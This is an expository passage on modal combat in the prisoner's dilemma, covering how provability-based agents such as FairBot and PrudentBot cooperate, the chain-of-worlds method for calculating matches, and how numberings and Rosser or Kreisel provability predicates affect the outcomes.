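James Payor proposed a third condition, A ↔ □(□A → B). The player cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates whenever the player's own cooperation is provable. Suppose two players with moves A and B both follow this rule, so B ↔ □(□B → A) also holds. PA then proves each line below.

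1. A → (□B → A), by logic.
2. □A → □(□B → A), by D1 and D2.
3. □A → B, since the right-hand side of line 2 is the condition for B.
4. □(□A → B), by D1.
5. A, since line 4 is the condition for A.

By symmetry, PA also proves B. This proof of mutual cooperation does not use D3, Löb's theorem, or an auxiliary sentence like the L in Löb's proof. When the players are copies of each other, the argument becomes Payor's lemma, which states that if PA proves □(□A → A) → A, then PA proves A.

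The forum post *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* shows how much simpler the argument for cooperation is with Payor's condition than with FairBot's. Kripke frames are diagrams of possible worlds used to test whether GL proves a formula. In the post, ruling out defection required looking two worlds deep for Payor's condition and four for FairBot's. The post compares the shorter argument to a person who imagines the opponent imagining them and stops there.

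The author later recognised that the new player was the original FairBot. The derivation for CIMCIC needs only small changes to show this. If B is provable, then so is □A → B, which gives A. Conversely, A implies □A as before, and therefore □□A. Together with □(□A → B), this gives □B. Payor's condition thus makes cooperation easier to prove, but the resulting player cooperates with no additional opponents.

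Because such rediscoveries kept happening, *Is there only one FairBot?* asks whether every unexploitable agent of rank 0 that cooperates with itself is FairBot under another description. A commenter worked out the answer with the AI model Claude. If the formula has no boxes inside boxes, the answer is yes. Every such formula combines □p, □¬p and □⊥, and only four of the combinations are unexploitable:

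| Formula | Against its own copy |
| --- | --- |
| ⊥ | defects |
| □⊥ | defects, if PA is consistent |
| □p ∧ ¬□⊥ | defects, since PA would have to prove its own consistency |
| □p | cooperates |

Nested boxes allow other players, such as the agent with the formula □□p, which cooperates exactly when PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates with itself by Löb's theorem, and it is unexploitable if PA is sound. Soundness also gives □□S and □S the same truth value for any sentence S, but PA does not prove □□S → □S in general, and PrudentBot's moves can depend on this difference. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot but defects against the □□p agent. That agent's move against DefectBot is equivalent to □□⊥, so PA+1 would have to prove its own consistency to prove that the agent defects there.

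Readers of the post on Kripke frames also tried to define PrudentBot without DefectBot, which one of them called "hacky". The post's author suggested a player that imagines two cases. The opponent should cooperate if there is a proof that the player cooperates, and defect if there is a proof that the player defects:

A ↔ □(□A → B) ∧ □(□¬A → ¬B).

Against FairBot, B is equivalent to □A. The first half then holds trivially, but the second becomes □(□¬A → ¬□A), which requires PA to prove that it does not prove both A and ¬A. That would amount to PA proving its own consistency, so the player defects against FairBot. The author noticed this problem and called it fatal. No adjustment can fix it, because the player has rank 0 once A is eliminated from the right-hand side, and by the rank-0 theorem no such player can both mutually cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot.

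### Why no modal agent is best

Earlier we saw that no formula does best against every opponent, because for each formula some player defects only against it. That player is not modal, so the argument does not rule out a best agent when all the players must be modal. Barasz and colleagues found several obstacles to such an agent.

TrollBot is a modal agent of rank 1 with the formula □q, where q stands for "the opponent cooperates with DefectBot". It cooperates exactly when PA proves q. CooperateBot scores 2 against TrollBot, while DefectBot, FairBot and PrudentBot score 1 each because they defect against DefectBot.

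We can use the same design to show that if two modal agents X and Y play differently against some modal agent W, neither does at least as well as the other against every modal opponent. Suppose that X cooperates with W and Y defects. Let Z be the agent that cooperates exactly when PA+n proves that its opponent cooperates with W. For a large enough n, Z cooperates with X, and if PA is sound, it defects against Y. If instead X defects against W and Y cooperates, let Z cooperate exactly when PA+n proves that its opponent defects against W. Either way, X gets at least 2 from Z and Y gets at most 1. Exchanging the roles of X and Y gives another opponent against which Y does better.

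JustBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with FairBot, so it too is a modal agent of rank 1. The player that cooperates only with FairBot exploits JustBot, but no modal agent can. FairBot and JustBot are behaviourally equivalent, so a modal opponent makes the same move against both, and if it defects, both defect too. Any standard that considers only matches against modal agents must therefore rate JustBot as highly as FairBot, although only FairBot is safe against every formula.

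The third obstacle is that each modal agent can rely on theories only up to some height in the tower. For each number K, WaitFairBot_K cooperates exactly when PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates with it. If PA is sound, PA+K is consistent, so the consistency requirement never changes the move. But a theory that proves that WaitFairBot_K cooperates must also prove that PA+K is consistent. PA cannot do this for any K, so FairBot defects against all of these agents. A version of FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+M would achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K when K is less than M, and mutual defection otherwise. Barasz and colleagues state, with only a sketch of the proof, that every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K once K is large enough.

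They still consider PrudentBot "good enough" among the modal agents one might expect to meet. They argue that some players ignore others' behaviour and some respond to it meaningfully, but that nobody should expect a TrollBot or a JustBot to arise naturally. They did not find a way to formalize this argument. They also suggest that the obstacles might disappear if agents could use quantifiers, for example to check whether the opponent is unexploitable by any player. This would make the theory much harder. Solving matches between modal agents depends on the fixed-point property, which the straightforward version of GL with quantifiers lacks, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

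Cooperation can be stable even though there is no best agent. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* points out that FairBot and PrudentBot form a strong Nash equilibrium, in which no group of players can benefit by switching together. Neither player can get more than 2 by switching alone, since both agents are unexploitable, and no pair of moves gives both players more than 2. The original Prisoner's Dilemma has no strong equilibrium, because two defectors would both gain by switching to cooperation.

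## What does it mean to read truth in the standard model as an action?

X cooperates with Y if the sentence X(Y) is true of the ordinary natural numbers, and defects if it is false. This definition doesn't require any theory to prove which is the case, although for every match between two modal agents, some theory PA+n does prove what each player does.

### One outcome for every match

The truth value of a sentence depends on the truth values of its parts. An equation between two numerical terms is true if both sides have the same value. ¬A is true exactly when A is false, and A ∧ B is true when both A and B are true. ∃y A(y) is true if A(n) is true for some number n, and ∀y A(y) is true if A(n) is true for every number n. These rules give each sentence exactly one truth value, so each match has exactly one pair of moves. But the rules for ∃ and ∀ refer to infinitely many numbers, so they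 determine the truth value without providing a way to calculate it.

A match between programs may have no outcome, because a program might never halt. Duclaux and colleagues define the result of a match only for sets of programs in which every program halts when it runs on any other. Defining actions by provability instead of truth would also leave some matches without an outcome. Suppose X cooperated if PA proved X(Y) and defected if PA proved ¬X(Y). FairBot would then have no move against DefectBot, because PA proves neither FairBot(DefectBot) nor its negation.

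A player's move can be fixed long before anyone knows what it is. For example, PA can express Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. As a player, this sentence cooperates with everyone because it is true. It already did so in 1900, although nobody knew this until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s.

For other players, such as the earlier example "PA+ω is consistent", no theory in the tower is strong enough to prove which action they take. Barasz and colleagues accept that such players exist, but reply that the kind of cooperation they want to study does not require them.

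### Cooperation that PA cannot prove

Let ConBot be the player "x = x and PA is consistent". If PA is sound, ConBot cooperates with everyone. FairBot's move against it satisfies

PA ⊢ FairBot(ConBot) ↔ □¬□⊥.

Löb's axiom, with ⊥ in place of A, gives □¬□⊥ → □⊥, and □⊥ implies that everything is provable. So the right-hand side is equivalent to □⊥, which is also the condition for FairBot to cooperate with DefectBot. FairBot therefore defects and gets 3, while ConBot gets 0.

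ConBot and CooperateBot make the same move against every opponent, yet FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against ConBot. The theorem that modal agents treat behaviourally equivalent opponents alike still holds, because behavioural equivalence requires PA to prove that the moves are the same. A modal agent responds to what PA can prove about its opponent's moves, and PA may be unable to prove what the opponent in fact does.

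A FairBot that searched for proofs in PA+1 would cooperate with ConBot, but it would still defect against the player "PA+1 is consistent". The same problem recurs with every stronger theory in the tower.

FairBot correctly judges a large class of opponents, those whose move against it amounts to the claim that some search succeeds, such as a search for a proof. If the claim is true, PA can prove it by checking the item that the search finds. CooperateBot, FairBot and PrudentBot all belong to this class. ConBot's sentence instead states that a search fails, because it states that no number codes a proof of a contradiction. If PA is sound, FairBot's only mistakes are defections against opponents that cooperate.

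### No agent matches true cooperation

We might want an agent T that makes no mistakes, meaning that for every opponent Y, T(Y) is true exactly when Y(T) is true. No agent meets both halves of this requirement, though each half is easy to meet alone. CooperateBot cooperates with every opponent that cooperates with it, and FairBot cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with it.

To see this, suppose T exists. The construction that gave us FairBot works for any formula ψ(x, y). If we take ψ to be ¬T(y), it gives a player Y such that, for every opponent Z,

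PA ⊢ Y(Z) ↔ ¬T(Y).

Y ignores its opponent and always does the opposite of what T does against Y. Now let T play Y.

1. Y(T) is true exactly when T(Y) is false, by the construction of Y.
2. T(Y) is true exactly when Y(T) is true, by the assumption about T.
3. T(Y) is therefore true exactly when it is false, which is impossible.

The result is Tarski's theorem in the form of a game. Every sentence S counts as a player that makes the same move against everyone, so S(T) is S. If T matched every player's move, then T, applied to the Gödel number of S, would be true exactly when S was true. T would then define truth for all sentences of arithmetic, and Tarski proved that no formula can do this. Conversely, if a formula did define truth, we could use it to write T.

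A richer language can define arithmetical truth. In second-order arithmetic, where formulas can also quantify over sets of numbers, one could write a player that matches every opponent written in the language of PA. But some opponents written in the richer language would defeat this player in the same way that Y defeats T.

A similar obstacle affects the suggestion by Barasz and colleagues that an agent might check whether its opponent is unexploitable. A true sentence, treated as a player, is exploitable because it cooperates even with DefectBot, while a false sentence is unexploitable because it never cooperates. If a formula were true of exactly the unexploitable agents, its negation would therefore define truth, which no formula in the language of PA can do. An agent that checks for unexploitability would need a richer language, or it would have to consider only a limited class of exploiters,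 such as modal agents.

### Why the model has to be the standard one

PA cannot prove its own consistency, so adding the false axiom □⊥ ("PA is inconsistent") to PA does not lead to a contradiction. By Gödel's completeness theorem, every consistent theory has a model, so some model satisfies both the axioms of PA and □⊥. A "proof" in such a model need not be a finite list of formulas.

Suppose we read the players' moves from this model. PA proves FairBot(DefectBot) ↔ □⊥, so the equivalence holds in the model. □⊥ is also true there, so FairBot cooperates with DefectBot and gets 0. Since □⊥ implies □S for every S, FairBot and PrudentBot both cooperate with everyone in this model. In the tournament between CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and PrudentBot, DefectBot would score 10 and each of the others 6. In the standard model, PrudentBot wins with 8 points and DefectBot scores 6.

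The choice of model affects only the matches whose outcome PA does not decide. PA proves that two FairBots cooperate, so they cooperate in every model. Some non-standard models make exactly the same sentences true as the standard model, so reading the moves from one of these would give the same results. The important requirement is that □S be true only if there is a proof of S that someone could, in principle, write down and check.

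Modal agents' moves against one another depend on finitely many questions of the form "does PA prove this sentence?", so it is enough that each of these questions has a definite answer. This is only a small part of the assumption that every sentence of arithmetic has a definite truth value, which a sceptic might doubt, particularly for sentences with long strings of alternating quantifiers.

### What a halting oracle would supply

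PA proves that FairBot cooperates whenever it does, but never proves that it defects. When FairBot defects, the proof search that Levine describes runs forever and never outputs a move.

Against some opponents, FairBot defects but no theory in the tower proves that it does. One such opponent is the sentence S, "PA+ω is inconsistent". If PA is sound, S is false, so as a player it always defects, and FairBot defects against it.

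1. A theory PA+n that proved FairBot's defection would prove ¬□S.
2. S claims that a search for a contradiction succeeds. PA proves S → □S for every claim of this kind, by the same reasoning as for D3. So PA+n would also prove ¬S, which states that PA+ω is consistent.
3. PA+ω contains PA+n, so it would prove its own consistency. Gödel's second theorem rules this out.

A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program eventually stops. FairBot could always determine its move by asking the oracle about a program that searches for a proof that the opponent cooperates and stops when it finds one. PrudentBot would need to ask two questions. The players on Arbital have a halting oracle for this reason, while LaVictoire and colleagues use an oracle that directly determines whether a sentence has a proof.

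The oracle answers questions about ordinary programs, including searches through PA-proofs, even when the proofs concern a player that uses the oracle. But it cannot predict what such a player will do. If it could, one player could use the oracle to find its opponent's move and copy it, while the opponent used the oracle to find the first player's move and did the opposite, which is a contradiction.

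The halting oracle is also not enough to determine the move of every formula. Deciding a sentence of the form "for every y there is a z such that …" may require infinitely many answers about halting. A stronger oracle, which answers whether programs that use the first oracle halt, could decide it. Each further alternation between ∀ and ∃ can require another level of oracle, and no level is enough for all sentences.

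### A chain of worlds

We can work out the result of a match between modal agents without an oracle. As we saw, each match reduces to a modal sentence without variables, and we can find its truth value with a diagram of possible worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At every world, ⊥ is false, ⊤ is true, and ¬, ∧ and → work in the usual way. The sentence □S holds at world n when S holds at every lower-numbered world.

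World 0 has no lower worlds, so every sentence of the form □S holds there, including □⊥. At world 1, □⊥ fails because ⊥ fails at world 0. In general, □ⁿ⊥ (⊥ with n boxes in front) holds at worlds 0 to n − 1 and fails from world n onwards.

Löb's axiom, □(□A → A) → □A, holds at every world in this chain. Suppose □(□A → A) held at some world and □A did not. Then A would fail at some lower world. At the lowest world where A fails, □A holds, because A holds at every world below it. So □A → A fails there, which contradicts □(□A → A) at the higher world. The other axioms of GL also hold at every world, and its rules preserve this property, so every theorem of GL holds at every world.

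For sentences without variables, the converse is also true. Icard and Joosten (2020), in *Provability and interpretability logics with restricted realizations*, use the fact that the truth of such a sentence at a world depends only on the length of the longest path down from that world. The chain therefore covers every case that arises in a branching diagram. A sound theory such as PA proves a variable-free modal sentence exactly when it holds at every world of the chain.

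Icard and Joosten also give a sentence that is true only at world n. It is ¬□ⁿ⊥ ∧ □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ in the notation used here. In arithmetic, it means that PA+n is inconsistent and every theory below it in the tower is consistent. World 0 thus corresponds to the non-standard models in which PA is inconsistent. The standard model corresponds to no world, because if PA is sound, every PA+n is consistent. We can still find what is true in the standard model by following the chain upwards.

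1. If S fails at some world, □S fails at every higher world. Otherwise □S holds everywhere. As *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner’s dilemma* points out, □S can therefore change its value only once.
2. A modal sentence without variables combines finitely many boxed sentences, ⊥ and ⊤ by means of the logical signs. It can change its value only finitely often, so from some world onwards the value stays the same.
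3. For a boxed sentence, this persistent value is its truth value in the standard model. If S holds at every world, PA proves S, so □S is true, and it also holds at every world. If S fails at some world, PA does not prove S, so □S is false, and it fails at every higher world.
4. The logical signs combine truth values in the same way at each world and in the standard model, so the persistent value is correct for the whole sentence.

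The chain also shows which theory can prove the result. PA+n adds the axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥, which holds exactly at worlds n and above, so PA+n proves the variable-free modal sentences that hold at all of those worlds.

### Calculating a match

In a fully modalized formula, every variable is inside a box, so a player's move at world n depends only on moves at lower worlds. We can therefore start at world 0 and work up the chain, calculating both players' moves at each world, without first finding the fixed point of the match.

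N is the player that cooperates exactly when PA does not prove that its opponent cooperates. When FairBot plays N, every box holds at world 0, so FairBot cooperates and N defects. At world 1, FairBot defects because N defected at world 0, and N still defects because FairBot cooperated there. At world 2, N cooperates because FairBot defected at world 1. Neither changes at later worlds, so in the standard model N cooperates and FairBot defects, as we found earlier from the fixed points.

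Arbital analyzes the same match and derives a sentence equivalent to ¬□□⊥ for N's move, but describes that sentence as false in arithmetic. The sentence is true if PA+1 is consistent. If it were false, N would defect.

A commenter on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* suggests thinking of the worlds as successive days in a discussion between the players. On the first day, day 0, every boxed claim counts as true, and once one becomes false, it stays false. In this picture, FairBot cooperates on day 0 and keeps cooperating as long as its opponent has cooperated on every earlier day. Only the moves the players finally settle on determine the payoffs, so the days are not rounds of a repeated game.

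The players have settled once the boxed parts of all the conditions involved, including those for matches with third parties, stay the same from one world to the next. These parts determine every move at a world, and therefore which boxes hold at the next world, so if none of them changes at one step, none will change later. Each part can change only once, so with b boxed parts, the values at world b are final.

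The table works out three matches. In the last one, the weakened PrudentBot makes both its searches in PA, so its condition is □p ∧ □¬q, where p stands for the opponent's move against it and q for the opponent's move against DefectBot. In the rows that give a player's move, "true" means the player cooperates.

| Sentence | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 onwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
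| **FairBot's move against DefectBot**, □⊥ | true | false | false | false |
| PrudentBot's DefectBot test on CooperateBot, □(¬□⊥ → ¬⊤) | true | true | false | false |
| **PrudentBot's move against CooperateBot** | true | true | false | false |
| Weakened PrudentBot's move against DefectBot | true | false | false | false |
| Its DefectBot test on its own copy | true | false | false | false |
| **Weakened PrudentBot's move against its own copy** | true | false | false | false |

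The sentence "FairBot cooperates with DefectBot" is true only at world 0. Its persistent value is false, so FairBot defects. PA+1 proves that FairBot defects because the sentence is false from world 1 onwards.

CooperateBot passes the first half of PrudentBot's condition at every world, so PrudentBot's move depends only on the DefectBot test. At world 0, ¬□⊥ is false, so the conditional ¬□⊥ → ¬⊤ is true. At world 1, ¬□⊥ is true and ¬⊤ is false, so the conditional fails. The boxed conditional depends only on lower worlds, so it still holds at world 1 and first fails at world 2. This is why proving PrudentBot's defection takes PA+2. PrudentBot cooperates at worlds 0 and 1 and defects from world 2 on, so a repeated move is not a safe reason to stop checking further worlds.

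The weakened PrudentBot cooperates with DefectBot at world 0, because every box holds there. Its copy therefore fails the DefectBot test from world 1 onwards, and the two copies defect against each other. The real PrudentBot avoids this because its test considers only worlds where ¬□⊥ is true. This excludes world 0, and the copy defects against DefectBot at every other world.

The same reasoning shows how strong the test's theory must be in general. Suppose the search for the opponent's cooperation uses PA+m. PrudentBot then cooperates with DefectBot at worlds 0 to m. The test must exclude all of these worlds, and a test in PA+t excludes only worlds 0 to t − 1, so t must be at least m + 1.

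The program that Barasz and colleagues wrote to calculate matches uses possible worlds too. It is fast even though deciding whether GL proves an arbitrary formula is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. *A primer on provability logic* suggests that the formulas of interest may mostly be too short for this to matter. For formulas with variables, the standard method described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy searches branching trees of worlds, but a match between modal agents leaves no variables, so a single chain of worlds is enough.

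### An opponent that waits

The chain also explains how WaitFairBot defeats agents that rely on a fixed level of the tower. For each number K, its condition is

WaitFairBot_K(X) ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → X(WaitFairBot_K)).

The first part is false at worlds 0 to K, so WaitFairBot_K defects against everyone there. From world K + 1 onwards, it cooperates as long as its opponent has cooperated at every lower world from K onwards, regardless of what the opponent did before world K.

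The table shows WaitFairBot₂ against the usual FairBot and against a version of FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+3. That version's action depends only on what its opponent does from world 3 onwards.

| Move | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 onwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FairBot against WaitFairBot₂ | cooperates | defects | defects | defects | defects |
| WaitFairBot₂ against FairBot | defects | defects | defects | defects | defects |
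| FairBot in PA+3 against WaitFairBot₂ | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| WaitFairBot₂ against FairBot in PA+3 | defects | defects | defects | cooperates | cooperates |

WaitFairBot₂ defects at world 0, so FairBot never cooperates after that world. The version of FairBot in PA+3 ignores the three worlds at which WaitFairBot₂ defects, so it keeps cooperating, and WaitFairBot₂ starts cooperating at world 3. But WaitFairBot₃ also defects at world 3, which is enough to end cooperation with the PA+3 version too.

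No modal agent that defects against DefectBot can avoid this problem by using a stronger theory. If X is such an agent, its move against DefectBot settles on defection at some world n. Let K be any number that is at least n.

1. WaitFairBot_K defects against everyone at worlds 0 to K − 1, just as DefectBot does.
2. X's move at world K depends only on what its opponent does at lower worlds, against X and against third parties. So X makes the same move there against WaitFairBot_K as against DefectBot, and defects.
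3. WaitFairBot_K requires cooperation at world K, so it defects against X at every later world.

Mutual cooperation therefore fails. In a footnote, Barasz and colleagues outline a proof of the stronger claim that X also defects, but this is not true of every X. One counterexample is the modal agent that cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent defects against CooperateBot. This agent defects against DefectBot, but it cooperates with WaitFairBot_K for every K, because WaitFairBot_K cooperates with CooperateBot and PA therefore cannot prove otherwise. WaitFairBot_K still defects against this agent, which gets 0.

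*Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* applies the same limitation to matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. A player could, at each world, make the move that would have beaten its opponent's move at the world before. Every modal opponent eventually settles on a move, so this player eventually beats it. The player is not modal, because two such players could go on changing their moves forever. But a version that stops adjusting after some world N is modal, and it beats every opponent that has settled by then. For any finite list of modal agents, a large enough N gives a modal agent that beats them all. The game has no Nash equilibrium, even if players may choose their modal agents at random, because either player can find an agent that wins with probability as close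 to 1 as they like.

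## Do the numbering, the proof predicate and the formal system affect who cooperates?

All the matches so far used the same Gödel numbering and the same formula for provability, and most players searched for proofs in PA. Each of these choices could be different, even between two players in the same match.

### Two players with different numberings

In the small coding, equations have the tag 1 and negations the tag 2. If we swap the tags, the formula x = x has the code ⟨2, 5⟩ + 1 = 55 instead of 42, and ¬(x = x) has the code ⟨1, 55⟩ + 1 = 3192 instead of 1979. The player "x is even" then defects against CooperateBot and cooperates with DefectBot, the opposite of what it did with the old tags, so it gets 3 from CooperateBot and 0 from DefectBot. Grabmayr, Halbach and Ye (2023) also mention the formula "x is even" in *Varieties of Self-Reference in Metamathematics*. They see little hope of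 a stable answer about sentences that state that their own codes are even, but expect properties such as provability to give more stable results.

CliqueBot compares codes, so it has the same weakness as "x is even". Suppose one author writes a CliqueBot with the old tags and another writes one with the new tags. The formulas differ, so their codes differ under either scheme, and the players defect against each other, as Barasz and colleagues point out. If the game gives every player its opponent's code under the old scheme, the second CliqueBot will also defect against an exact copy of itself, barring a coincidence, because it compares that code with its own code under the new scheme.

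FairBot uses codes only to pick out a sentence and to describe proofs of it. Let F₁ be a FairBot written with the old tags and F₂ one written with the new tags, which translates any code it receives from the old scheme. Let A be the sentence F₁(F₂) and B the sentence F₂(F₁). If □₁ and □₂ are the provability predicates for the two schemes, then

PA ⊢ A ↔ □₁B,
PA ⊢ B ↔ □₂A.

The earlier proof that two FairBots cooperate used a single box. It still works with □₁ as that box if PA proves □₁A → □₂A, since □₁A then implies B, just as □₁B implies A. To prove □₁A → □₂A, PA has to show that every number coding a proof of A under the old scheme translates to one coding a proof of A under the new scheme. This is routine for the swapped tags, because we can translate a proof line by line, and PA can prove by induction on the number of lines that the result is still a proof. So the two FairBots cooperate.

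### What makes a numbering acceptable

Under some numberings, even theorems about provability fail. Grabmayr (2018), in *On the Invariance of Gödel's Second Theorem with regard to Numberings*, describes one that gives even codes to the theorems of PA and odd codes to all other expressions. Under this numbering, the formula "x is even" is true of exactly the theorems and satisfies all three derivability conditions. But PA proves that the code of 0 = S0 is odd, so it also proves that 0 = S0 is "not provable" in this sense, contrary to Gödel's second theorem.

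The numbering would also make "x is even" a much better player. If we count a formula with a free variable as a theorem when PA proves it for every number, "x is even" cooperates with exactly those opponents that PA proves to cooperate with everyone. If the numbering instead gave even codes to the true sentences, "x is even" would match the move of every opponent that is a sentence. As we saw, no formula can do this under the small coding, by Tarski's theorem.

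Nobody could use these numberings, because finding the code of a sentence would require already knowing whether it was provable or true. Grabmayr therefore argues that a numbering is acceptable only if a program can determine whether a number codes an expression and can calculate the code of a compound expression from the codes of its parts. Grabmayr also constructs a numbering that meets the second requirement for every operation except negation, and even this single exception is enough for Gödel's second theorem to fail.

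A theorem that Anatoly Mal'cev proved in 1961 implies that a program can translate between any two acceptable numberings. Given a code under the first, it can generate expressions until it finds the one with that code, then compute that expression's code under the second. Using these translations, Grabmayr shows that the diagonal lemma, Tarski's theorem, Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem hold for every acceptable numbering. He also shows that each of these numberings has a suitable provability predicate, so we can write a FairBot under any of them, and it cooperates with a copy of itself.

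When the players use different numberings, the argument for cooperation also needs PA to prove □₁A → □₂A. PA might be unable to prove this if F₂ looks for proofs coded under a new numbering, because a program can translate every code correctly even though PA cannot prove that the translation always has a value. Grabmayr gives an example of an acceptable numbering with this defect. F₂ could instead translate only the code of A into the old numbering and look for proofs there. PA then has to verify only one value of the translation, which it can always do.

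Under some acceptable numberings, a formula can contain the numeral for its own code, which never happens in the small coding. *Self-reference Upfront* (Grabmayr and Visser, 2020) studies "self-referential" numberings, under which every formula A(x) has a number n such that A(n) has the code n. CliqueBot could then be the formula x = k, where k is its own code. FairBot could be Prov(sub(x, f)), where f is its own code. Under the small coding, that formula was JustBot, which is exploitable because its code is not f.

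Many logicians have dismissed self-referential numberings as contrived, because with ordinary numerals they can't give every expression a larger code than its parts. Grabmayr and Visser constructed a computable self-referential numbering that does, by writing numerals in a compact, binary style. The choice of numbering affects how directly a player can refer to itself, but not whether FairBot cooperates with its copy.

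### Kreisel's predicate

FairBot's move against its own copy is a Henkin sentence, which is a sentence that PA proves equivalent to its own provability. Kreisel's 1953 reply to Henkin used a loose standard for expressing provability, under which a formula P qualifies if, for every sentence with code s, PA proves P(s) exactly when it proves the sentence. Halbach and Visser present a simpler version of Kreisel's examples that Henkin suggested.

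The example uses a language with symbols for computable functions. The diagonal lemma then gives a term t whose value is the code of the sentence

t ≠ t ∧ Prov(t).

Now define a new predicate,

Prov_K(x) = x ≠ t ∧ Prov(x).

Putting t in place of x gives the sentence we started from, Prov_K(t), whose code is t. So Prov_K(t) expresses its own provability in the new sense. PA refutes it because t ≠ t is false. The new predicate still meets Kreisel's standard, because it differs from Prov only for the sentence with code t, which PA does not prove if PA is consistent.

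If we build a FairBot from Prov_K in the usual way, it still cooperates with its copy, because the sentence that determines its move against the copy has a code other than t, and the two predicates agree on that sentence. Halbach and Visser make the corresponding point about Henkin sentences, but add that if the predicate is adjusted further, even the usual construction gives a refutable sentence.

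For players, the adjustment is to exclude the sentence that determines self-play. Take ψ(x, y) to be

sub(x, y) ≠ sub(y, y) ∧ Prov(sub(x, y)).

The construction that gave us FairBot turns this into a player K that cooperates with Z exactly when PA proves Z(K) and Z(K) is not the same sentence as K(K). K defects against its own copy, and PA proves that it does, so PA does not prove K(K). K therefore still cooperates with an opponent exactly when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with K. Our first description of FairBot in words thus fits both players, although two FairBots get 2 each and two copies of K get 1 each.

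K is almost the reverse of CliqueBot. It defects against an exact copy of itself, but if we put a double negation in front of K's formula, as we did earlier with FairBot, the original and the rewritten player cooperate with each other. Neither player's excluded sentence comes up in that match, so each player's condition is the same as in a match between two FairBots. K also cooperates with FairBot for the same reason.

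Löb's theorem does not apply to K's self-play because D2 fails for K's predicate, □ₖ. Here □ₖS means "S is provable and is not the excluded sentence K(K)".

1. PA ⊢ □ₖ(⊥ → E), because PA proves ⊥ → E, and this is a different sentence from E.
2. If D2 held, PA would prove □ₖ⊥ → □ₖE.
3. PA refutes □ₖE, so it would prove ¬□ₖ⊥.
4. For ⊥, the new box agrees with the old one, so PA would prove ¬□⊥, which is its own consistency.

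A change of numbering can have the same effect without any change to the formula. Grabmayr and colleagues start with a numbering in which every expression has an even code and PA refutes Prov(m) for every odd m. They then pick a suitable odd m and change only one code, giving the sentence Prov(m) the code m. This sentence now expresses its own provability, and PA refutes it. Löb's theorem still holds for the altered numbering because that numbering is computable, but the theorem no longer covers Prov, because Prov doesn't satisfy the derivability conditions under the new codes.

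Kreisel's standard guarantees very little of the logic we have used to work out matches. Kurahashi, in *The provability logic of all provability predicates*, proves that all provability predicates share only the modal principles of propositional logic and the rule corresponding to D1, so D2 and Löb's axiom can fail.

### Rosser's predicate

One could object that nobody would write K's predicate except to cause trouble. Barkley Rosser had a better reason for his. He used it in 1936 to strengthen Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. In Rosser's sense, S is provable if it has a proof and no number up to the code of that proof codes a proof of ¬S:

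Provᴿ(S) = ∃p (Proof(p, S) ∧ ∀q ≤ p ¬Proof(q, ¬S)).

Here S and ¬S stand for their codes. If PA is consistent, no sentence has both a proof and a refutation, so the second condition excludes nothing and the predicate, like Prov, is true of exactly the theorems of PA.

But PA can prove more about Provᴿ. Suppose PA refutes S, with a refutation coded by q. A proof of S counts only if its code is smaller than q, and PA can prove, case by case, that none of these finitely many numbers codes a proof of S. So whenever PA refutes S, it also proves ¬Provᴿ(S). In particular, PA proves ¬Provᴿ(⊥), which expresses PA's consistency in Rosser's sense.

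The usual proof of Gödel's second theorem would rule this out if D1, D2 and D3 all held. D1 holds, so D2 or D3 must fail, as *Rosser provability and normal modal logics* (2018) explains. Which of them fails depends on the details of the proof predicate.

Let R be FairBot with Provᴿ in place of Prov. If PA is sound, R is unexploitable because, like FairBot, it cooperates only when there is a proof that its opponent does. PA refutes the sentence that DefectBot cooperates with R, so PA proves that R defects against DefectBot, whereas proving this for FairBot requires PA+1. This gives R an advantage over FairBot, since R would pass PrudentBot's DefectBot test even if PrudentBot ran the test in PA.

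The price is the proof of self-cooperation. R's move against its copy is a sentence S such that

PA ⊢ S ↔ Provᴿ(S).

For the ordinary predicate, Löb's theorem would now give us S. In the proof of that theorem, lines 3 to 5 depend on D2 and line 6 depends on D3, so at least one of these steps fails for Rosser's predicate. The theorem itself is false for this predicate, because PA proves Provᴿ(⊥) → ⊥ but, if it is consistent, does not prove ⊥.

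The equivalence also doesn't determine what R does. Kurahashi (2014), in *Rosser-type Henkin sentences and local reflection principles*, notes that every sentence that PA proves or refutes is equivalent to its own Rosser provability. For example, 0 = 0 and 0 = 1 both satisfy the equivalence. If PA proves S, the two copies of R cooperate. If PA refutes S, they defect, and PA proves that they do.

S might also be independent, in which case the copies defect but PA cannot prove that they do. Kurahashi showed that some Rosser predicates have independent sentences of this kind, while for others every sentence of this kind is provable or refutable. *On the Truth of Gödelian and Rosserian Sentences* (2020) points out that both kinds of Rosser predicate can come from standard proof predicates.

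The differences come from the order of proofs. Rosser's definition depends on whether a proof of S or a proof of ¬S has the smaller code, and rearranging the codes can change what PA can prove about this. Kurahashi's construction rearranges proofs so that PA can prove that the same sentences are provable in the ordinary sense as before. PA therefore proves that the ordinary FairBot's old and new conditions are equivalent, so the change doesn't affect what FairBot does. PA need not prove the same equivalence for R's condition.

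### FairBots with different theories

Players may also search for proofs in different theories. As long as we read their moves from the standard model, the rules of the game stay the same, and only the condition for cooperating changes. Barasz and colleagues state that two such FairBots cooperate if there is a theory T such that Löb's theorem applies to T, both players' theories prove everything T proves, and T can prove that they do.

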